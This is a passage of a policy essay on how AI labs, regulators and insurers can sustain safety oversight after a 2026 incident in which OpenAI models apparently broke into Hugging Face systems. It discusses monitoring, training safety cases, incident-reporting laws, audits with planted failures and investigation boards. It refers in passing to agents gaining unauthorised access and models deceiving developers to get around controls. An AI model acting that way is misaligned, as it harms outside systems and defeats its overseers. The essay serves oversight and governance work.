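| Publishing the findings of serious investigations | Guideline in September | Lapses | No outsider is waiting on a fixed date |

The strongest entries are physical or automatic. The automatic stop, which 日本時事新聞 reported in November, improves on August's rule, under which people who received an alert were expected to pause the work themselves. The weakest entries depend on somebody reading, rehearsing or publishing something.

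OpenAI's documents make this sorting harder than necessary. In August, OpenAI listed several tools under "Changes made" that it was still developing, including one for shutting down tests across the company. It also changed how it grouped its safeguards, from four aims in August to three kinds of practice in September and three stages of a model's life in November. Readers have to match the items by hand to find out what became of an August promise. A lab should keep one numbered list, update it in public and mark each item as working, unfinished or withdrawn.

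A lab can also make a promise harder to drop by putting it in a document that the law already requires. OpenAI's (2026) Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally assesses the framework at least once a year and, under EU rules, reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. These reviews happen whether or not there has been an incident. But the framework applies mainly to released models, and to internal use only in some cases. The model that did most of the damage in July was for internal research only.

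### Paying for monitoring

Monitoring is the commitment with the largest running cost. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 units of computing for every 100 monitored, or about a sixth of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers, so monitoring uses machines that researchers could otherwise use. Switching the monitors off would let researchers run about 20% more work immediately, while the harm might not appear for years.

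A lab can pay for monitoring from a central safety budget or add it to the price of every run. A central budget is simpler and makes the total easy to see, but one person can cut it in one meeting. If the cost is part of each run, there is no separate line to cut, and a team that wants to go without monitors has to ask for an exemption. Teams will then look for reasons to be exempt, so the number of exemptions is worth tracking. Adding the cost to each run is the better choice for a lab that expects its concern about safety to fade.

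### Safety cases for training

The AI industry is beginning to adopt the offshore oil industry's safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them in terms of deployment. In September OpenAI applied them to training, which matters because July's incident happened long before any release.

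OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that labs should have a safety case, meaning structured safety documentation, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 describes the proposal in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The safety case covers how the lab trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The lab must also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone finds a flaw that undermines the case.

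A lab can hold leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) says the lab should also be able to find every later use of a misbehaving model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so it can undo the effects.

The people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case assumed the plane was safe, and the dissent report is a sensible answer to that mistake. Letting any one person veto the run resembles the US Navy's submarine programme, where any of three offices can hold a boat in port. Under the British offshore regime, an outside regulator has to accept the safety case and running without one is a crime, but neither rule applies here. Everyone with a veto works for the company, and one of them, the research leader, may also be responsible for the run.

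OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they can't yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises. On 6 July, OpenAI could have truthfully written in a safety case that it had removed the shared password and blocked the known route, but the case would have been wrong about the danger within two days. Someone writing a good dissent report might have asked what else the models could reach, but nobody can be sure.

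An oil platform's operator must thoroughly review its safety case every five years, while an AI lab that needs one for each large training run will write several a year. This frequency is an advantage because it keeps up the habit of writing safety cases without an accident, but it also makes copying tempting. After a year, the lab should check how much of each case repeats the last one, whether any dissent report changed a run, and whether anybody has used the veto.

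### The first year

The lab now has to measure whether its attention is fading. Suppose that before an incident, a lab's monitors checked 40% of the runs in which models used tools, and that afterwards they checked nearly all of them. The monitors raise about 100 alerts for every 10,000 runs they check. Before the incident, that meant about 40 alerts for every 10,000 total runs, and staff spent 20 hours on them, or about half an hour each. Straight after the incident, staff spent 100 hours on about 100 alerts, or about an hour each. The number of runs doubles over the year.

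| Month | Runs | Share monitored | Total review hours | Hours per 10,000 runs | Rise above the old 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 98% | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | 23,800 | 98% | 182 | 77 | 57 |
| 6 | 28,300 | 97% | 170 | 60 | 40 |
| 9 | 33,600 | 97% | 162 | 48 | 28 |
| 12 | 40,000 | 96% | 160 | 40 | 20 |

A manager who watched only the share of runs monitored would see almost no change. Total review hours are even more misleading, because they seem to settle at about 160, as if part of the response had become permanent. Growth in the number of runs hides the decline. Measured per 10,000 runs, the increase in review hours after the incident halves every six months, and the table shows no sign that any of it will last.

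The lab sets its floor at about 50 hours, enough to spend half an hour on each of the nearly 100 alerts per 10,000 runs. At the six-month half-life, review hours will fall below that between months eight and nine. If they returned to the old 20, staff would have only 12 minutes per alert, less than before the incident, because the monitors now produce more alerts. Hiring and training reviewers takes about three months, so the lab also sets a warning line at 65 hours, a level it will reach in month five.

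The lab needs to decide in advance what happens when review falls to the floor. A report to the board is easy to arrange, but it is also easier to ignore than a cap on runs. Under a cap, the 160 hours of review in month twelve would allow only 32,000 of the 40,000 runs. Researchers who wanted the other 8,000 would have to find another 40 hours of review, which would give them a reason to argue for more reviewers.

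One year of readings isn't enough to prove that the whole rise is temporary, but the floor works however much of the rise lasts. The lab could still stay above the floor by setting the monitors to raise fewer alerts. To catch this, it can plant known bad runs each month and count how many the reviewers find.

### After the first year

The lab should schedule later checks during the first quarter after the incident, while money is easy to get. Eighteen months and three years after the incident are reasonable dates. If the temporary rise in safety attention has a six-month half-life, an eighth of it remains at eighteen months and about 2% at three years. For OpenAI, the checks would fall in January 2028 and July 2029.

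The outsiders who ran the first inquiry are a good choice for the follow-up, because they know what they were told the first time. Their visit to OpenAI took at most 18 person-days on site, which is tiny compared with the cost of monitoring, though writing the report took longer. A new team would know less but would also have fewer friends at the lab. Either way, the lab should pay in advance and give up the right to cancel.

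The checkers can pick five commitments at random and ask for evidence that each still works. They can also ask staff who joined after the incident why a safeguard exists, and replay the original alarm without warning to see who responds. It is better to fix the month of the check and keep the day secret, because people would prepare for a known date such as the anniversary. If someone asks to postpone the check or fold it into a general audit, the lab has probably stopped treating the incident as important.

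### Where the industrial analogy breaks

Most of this advice comes from plants and submarines that last for decades, and AI labs differ from them in several ways.

Labs replace models within months, so a promise about one model soon stops mattering. They can avoid this by writing rules about capabilities or activities. OpenAI's August monitoring rule for models "of Sol capability or higher" applies to every later model that is at least as capable, whereas its extra rule for Astra named a single model. Rules based on capability also weaken over time, though more slowly. Once every model a lab uses is above the threshold, the rule covers all of them, and somebody will propose raising the threshold to save money. Raising it may be reasonable, but a named person should be responsible for the decision.

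Labs also grow fast, so within two years most staff may not remember an incident. This makes written reasons and training for newcomers more urgent than in an oil company. Models do part of the monitoring at labs, which is a partial remedy that refineries lack. OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work. Boredom and staff turnover don't affect automated monitoring, so this part of safety attention won't fade gradually. It will stay level until someone cuts its budget, then drop at once. A rule about who may cut that budget is therefore more useful than an estimate of the half-life of attention.

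A stronger objection is that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI made this argument in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and said its own pauses had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It wants shared thresholds at which every developer must show that its safeguards are adequate, but it has not settled where the first one should be or how to pass it. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September that AI development needs to slow down, though ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) stressed that slowing down is harder than agreeing to it.

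So far, a lab that pauses has not been alone for long. Two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic disclosed that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI still released Astra in September. These pauses were short and came when every lab was under scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what labs would do in a quiet year. Competition gives us good reason to expect expensive measures such as monitoring to shrink, but it hardly justifies dropping a named owner or a dated check, which cost almost nothing.

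The hazard also changes. A steam boiler in 1900 failed in much the same ways as one in 1870, but each new generation of models can do things that the last could not. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The lesson that a particular server was vulnerable was out of date within days, but the lesson that on-call staff let a flagged test continue is likely to stay useful much longer because it concerns people. Investigators should separate technical findings from findings about people, and expect to revisit the technical ones often.

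Lessons from past incidents can become obsolete, and a lab then has good reason to retire the rules based on them. OpenAI has said this about its own safety framework, which it wrote mostly in 2023 and now considers outdated for models that can hack on their own. Outdated rules use up time and computing power, and staff who have to follow them learn that rules don't matter. But NASA's managers also thought they were correcting an overreaction when they undid the reforms made after Challenger, and outsiders can't tell whether a lab is retiring a rule sensibly or forgetting why it exists.

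Whenever a lab retires a rule, it can write a short note explaining why. The note should state what the rule guarded against, what has changed since, what replaces it, and who approved the decision. If the rule was public, the note should be too. The lab should avoid retiring rules in the weeks before a launch, when it has most to gain from doing so. Readers can check whether OpenAI follows this practice by comparing its next framework with the current one. They can see whether the duty to pause development at the Critical level remains, and what OpenAI says about any duty it has removed.

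## What regulators and insurers of AI can do

A lab can withdraw most of the promises it makes to itself. Regulators, investigators and insurers can make that harder, but only if their work continues in years when AI is out of the news, and much of the current oversight depends on people being worried.

### Incident reports

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's will apply from January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties, which are detailed in a code of practice that developers can sign. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and a summary of the EU code by the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025).

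| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Signatories, for their most capable models |
| What | "Critical safety incidents" | The same definition | "Serious incidents", with a timeline and root cause analysis |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
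| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Follow-up | Optional | Not specified | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Contact in a quiet year | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same, every three months | Reviews of safety reports at least every six months |

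The American laws probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as a death or more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and the researchers it had invited in.

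A threshold this high produces almost no reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries. It cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, and an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI has one accident every three years that meets the legal definition, and the figure of 300 holds, there would be about 100 near misses a year, and the state would hear about none of them.

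Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model got into an outside system without permission, so nobody would have to decide whether the model had been deceptive. This would produce many reports, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Requiring only a short notice, with a fuller report if the regulator asks for one, would limit the work.

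California also makes poor use of what victims know. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Under SB 53, the state must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public, and a report from Hugging Face would have counted as one from the public.

The quarterly summaries are the part of these laws most likely to keep working through a period without accidents, because they are due whether or not anything has gone wrong. But a developer only has to summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use, so a developer that does no assessments may have nothing to send. California also lets developers choose another "reasonable" schedule.

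### What happens to a report

California must send its legislature and governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. Both states must anonymize and aggregate the incidents in their reports. These rules suit an industry with thousands of firms better than frontier AI, where very few companies build the models. A report that counts only one incident will either reveal which company had it or contain almost no information.

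Neither law requires anyone to send the lessons back to the labs. The state could do this cheaply. Within, say, 90 days of an incident, it could send every covered developer a circular explaining how the failure happened, without naming the company, and require each one to report what it had changed. The duty to answer matters more than the circular, since NASA's lessons database shows that few people look up a lesson unless they have to. Experts at a 2025 meeting described in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* doubted that regulators usually have the expertise to interpret what developers tell them. If the state couldn't write the circular, that would probably mean it hadn't understood the developer's report.

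Wei and Heim explain why one reporting system seldom serves both learning and punishment. People report freely only if their reports can't hurt them, but a regulator needs to use those reports to hold companies to account. SB 53 combines the two aims awkwardly. It fines a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report and exempts reports from public-records requests, but it has no clause that stops a court from using them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery.

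AI labs have the same worry. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that companies avoid writing down harms because plaintiffs' lawyers could use the records against them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and has collected public reports of AI failures since 2018. He says companies and governments have not shared data as he hoped. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 loss-of-control incidents it allegedly hid, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The suit may lead labs to disclose sooner, but it may also discourage them from searching their old logs, since a lab can't hide incidents it hasn't found.

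Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether prompt reporting earns any protection. NASA's aviation scheme offers that protection, but it is hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 railroads joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join, because developers compete hard and share little. They also cite evidence that compulsion can work. State laws that required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%. Regulators could therefore let developers report near misses through a voluntary, protected channel, but keep requiring them to report anything that involves an outsider's systems.

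### Checks that come round anyway

Illinois has gone furthest, with a law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. New York had planned outside audits too, but the final law left them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

California requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the state has no systematic way to check whether they do. Enforcement has to start with a whistleblower, a news story or the attorney general's suspicions. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating. *OpenAI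 may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models. Watchdog groups are useful, but their donors and readers lose interest too.

Illinois's audit requirement could also be weakened or repealed before it takes effect, because the first audits come about a year and a half after the law's signing in July 2026. The American chemical safety rules lost most of their new provisions during similar gaps, before companies had spent anything on compliance. Illinois could narrow the gap by requiring companies to appoint an auditor during 2027.

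The content of an audit matters as much as its frequency. The chemical industry's certified management systems had no detectable effect on accidents, so audits that only compare a lab's paperwork with its framework may have just as little effect. It would be better for auditors to plant a misbehaving model run and time how long the lab takes to stop it.

An audit on a fixed date each year happens without anyone having to notice that one is needed. But a lab that releases a model every four months will release three between audits. Requiring an audit when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability would catch a new model sooner, though at present the lab itself decides when that has happened. A good compromise would be to require a yearly audit, plus an extra one whenever a lab trains a model with, for instance, four times the computing power of the last one audited. Computing power is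 an imperfect measure of danger, but a lab would find it harder to dispute than capability.

Other states should copy how New York funds its new AI oversight office, which lives on fees from the developers it oversees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The US Chemical Safety Board, by contrast, has to defend its budget every year, and usually needs people to remember why it exists. New York's fines are less impressive. A developer that fails to file its disclosure statement, due every two years, risks a fine of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for this part of the law, a full year of daily fines is less than 0.1% of revenue.

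### Investigators who need an invitation

OpenAI chose to let outside researchers study the Hugging Face attack, and it set the terms, which the report by METR and Redwood Research describes. The researchers had two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to resolve their questions about how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments, and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. It gave them more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and roughly $400,000 of free computing, and they took no payment. The formal scope began on 26 June, earlier than the week of 7 July that Fortune reported, but almost every transcript they read dated from that week or later. They could not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs.

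OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR wrote that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgment calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this. But even honest investigators have to consider how companies will react if they rely on those companies to invite them.

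A few weeks earlier, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need access to the models and their training data, interviews with staff, and tests of what happens when developers remove parts of that data, according to The Decoder. This could take months. The August inquiry established what the agents did and partly explained why, but it did not cover the earlier incidents during training, where the cause may lie.

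The alternative is a standing board with a legal right of entry. About ten years ago, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Wei and Heim say companies trust the NTSB because it has no regulatory power, is distant from politics, and lets outside parties take part, which gives them access to the findings.

The US has tried something similar for hacking, with discouraging results. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board of officials and company executives, which published a scathing report on Microsoft's security in 2024. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies. The board was based on an executive order and had no power to compel evidence, so the administration could end it with a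 single letter.

An AI board would therefore need its own statute, and preferably funding like New York's. It would also need the power to make labs preserve models and transcripts, and labs would have to answer its recommendations by a deadline, as the Department of Transportation does. At $400,000 each, the computing for ten investigations a year would cost $4 million, less than a third of the chemical board's usual budget. Finding investigators may be a bigger obstacle than money for the board's work, because the labs pay much better.

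A board like this would have work even in quiet years if it could choose to investigate near misses. If it had to wait for a death, it might sit idle for years, which would make it easy to abolish.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's closest equivalent to the nuclear institute is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. The forum publishes technical papers on topics such as safety frameworks, but it has no public scheme for inspecting or grading members.

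In that respect it does less than Responsible Care, whose members at least had a code to measure themselves against, but it has a small membership with real technical knowledge. Sharing can prevent accidents when members have a weakness in common. In the summer of 2026, for example, Meta and Anthropic both had trouble with test environments that the same contractor ran.

The Forum lacks the regulator and the shared liability that backed the nuclear institute. Utilities also sold electricity in separate regions, so an engineer from one could walk around another's plant without learning anything commercially valuable. AI labs compete for the same customers, so an inspection scheme would have to use the Forum's own staff. Wei and Heim list competition law among the legal questions that deter reporting, so the government would also have to make clear that sharing safety information does not break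 it.

On 4 September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to create a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). If the companies create one, outsiders can judge it by whether members must accept scheduled inspections and whether refusals are reported to anyone outside the pact.

### Insurance

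Insurers have mostly been backing away from covering AI. In 2025 several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Standard wording that lets general liability insurers exclude generative AI became available in January 2026. These exclusions protect insurers but don't make labs safer, because an insurer has no reason to inspect what it doesn't cover.

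A small specialist market for AI insurance is growing. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for AI errors in 2025, and a start-up called AIUC combines a safety standard, an audit and an insurance policy. These firms test a product before they insure it, somewhat like the boiler insurers of the 1860s. But their customers are mainly businesses that use or sell AI agents. A chatbot misquoting a price is an insurable risk, but a model escaping from a training run is not, at least for now.

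AI labs can buy only limited insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Suppose a lab has $300 million of cover and a one in 500 chance each year of causing a $3 billion accident. An inspection programme that halves the chance saves society $3 million a year on average, but saves the insurer only $300,000. If the programme costs $1 million a year, the insurer won't pay for it.

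One answer to this problem is for AI labs to share liability for accidents, as American nuclear utilities do. The utilities' pool totals over $14 billion, from about 95 reactors at more than $150 million each. Six AI labs would have to promise about $2.4 billion each to match it. The largest could afford that, and each would then have a strong reason to care about the others' safety. Smaller labs might not survive the obligation. The pool would also make it harder for new labs to start, and existing members might favor it for that reason.

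AI insurance is too new to show whether its prices rise after an incident and then fall, as reinsurance prices do. If they do, discounts for good safety will shrink in quiet years, and the law may need to require labs to pass inspections, as it did for boiler owners. Regulators could help straight away by giving insurers anonymised data from confidential incident reports, which insurers can't otherwise use to price risk.

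### Objections

People who understand frontier AI are scarce, and they move between the labs, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, is an example. One of its thirteen authors now works at the California office that receives the reports, another works at Anthropic, and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI. The guide discloses this, and there is nothing improper about it. But critics fear that regulators drawn from such a small group will come to see safety as the labs do. Barring people from moving for a year or two would help, but it would make recruitment even harder. Separating the investigators from the regulator probably does more, because each then has a reason to notice when the other is too lenient with a lab.

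Others object that California's reporting portal is confidential and its reports are exempt from public-records law. Some delay in publishing is reasonable, because details of how a model broke out of a test could help an attacker. Permanent secrecy is harder to defend, because it prevents outsiders from finding out whether the state did anything. Publishing each report on a fixed date, after the lab has repaired the flaw, would protect users without requiring anyone to remember to ask for it.

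Rules about AI also become outdated quickly. The 10^26 threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, and it may miss dangerous ones trained with less computing power. SB 53 orders the California Department of Technology to review its key definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department has been collecting comments, but it can only recommend changes for the legislature to pass. New York's office can write rules itself, which is faster, but a later administration can undo a rule much more easily than a law, as happened with chemical plants. Legislators could put the parts that must last, such as the yearly audit and the quarterly summary, into the statute and leave the definitions to the regulator.

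The federal government may override these state laws. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and the Senate bill that stalled in September would have done so. Companies have a fair complaint about duplication. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, across 22 agencies. The three state AI laws overlap much less awkwardly because they share a definition. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, and requires it to withdraw that acceptance if the federal standard stops qualifying. If Congress wants one national system, it could adopt the same principle and override state rules only while the federal ones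 are at least as strong.

### Preparing for the next window

Congress had a relevant bill before the Hugging Face attack. H.R. 9333, introduced in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports. It was about five weeks old when OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack, and it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. The Senate talks stalled partly over how far to go, so it may help to put the least disputed measures in a separate bill. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already know how to collect reports of software flaws and companies are used to providing them. Supporters could reintroduce a narrow bill in January that names an agency and a budget and leaves out the disputes over liability and state law.

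They could also act while the industry is open to regulation. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It has also voluntarily disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* noted that the disclosure came as the debate on AI safety was heating up. Companies may disclose less when the debate cools, so a legislature that wants these disclosures to continue should require them while the largest lab is asking for stricter rules.

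Legislators can avoid relying on the attention that follows an accident by writing the response into law beforehand. For example, a law might require a lab whose model breaks into someone else's system to admit investigators chosen by the regulator within 30 days. Congress or a state could debate the requirement calmly before an accident, and it would take effect when one happened. The danger is that a lab will avoid finding out about a break-in or telling anyone about it. The trigger should therefore be something a victim can report, as Hugging Face could have, and the first consequence should be an inquiry rather than a fine.

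Triggers can also reduce a lab's burden. A lab that caught every planted failure in three yearly audits might move to an audit every two years, then return to yearly audits after its first miss. The law would then relax based on evidence that the safeguards work, which a few years without bad news cannot provide.
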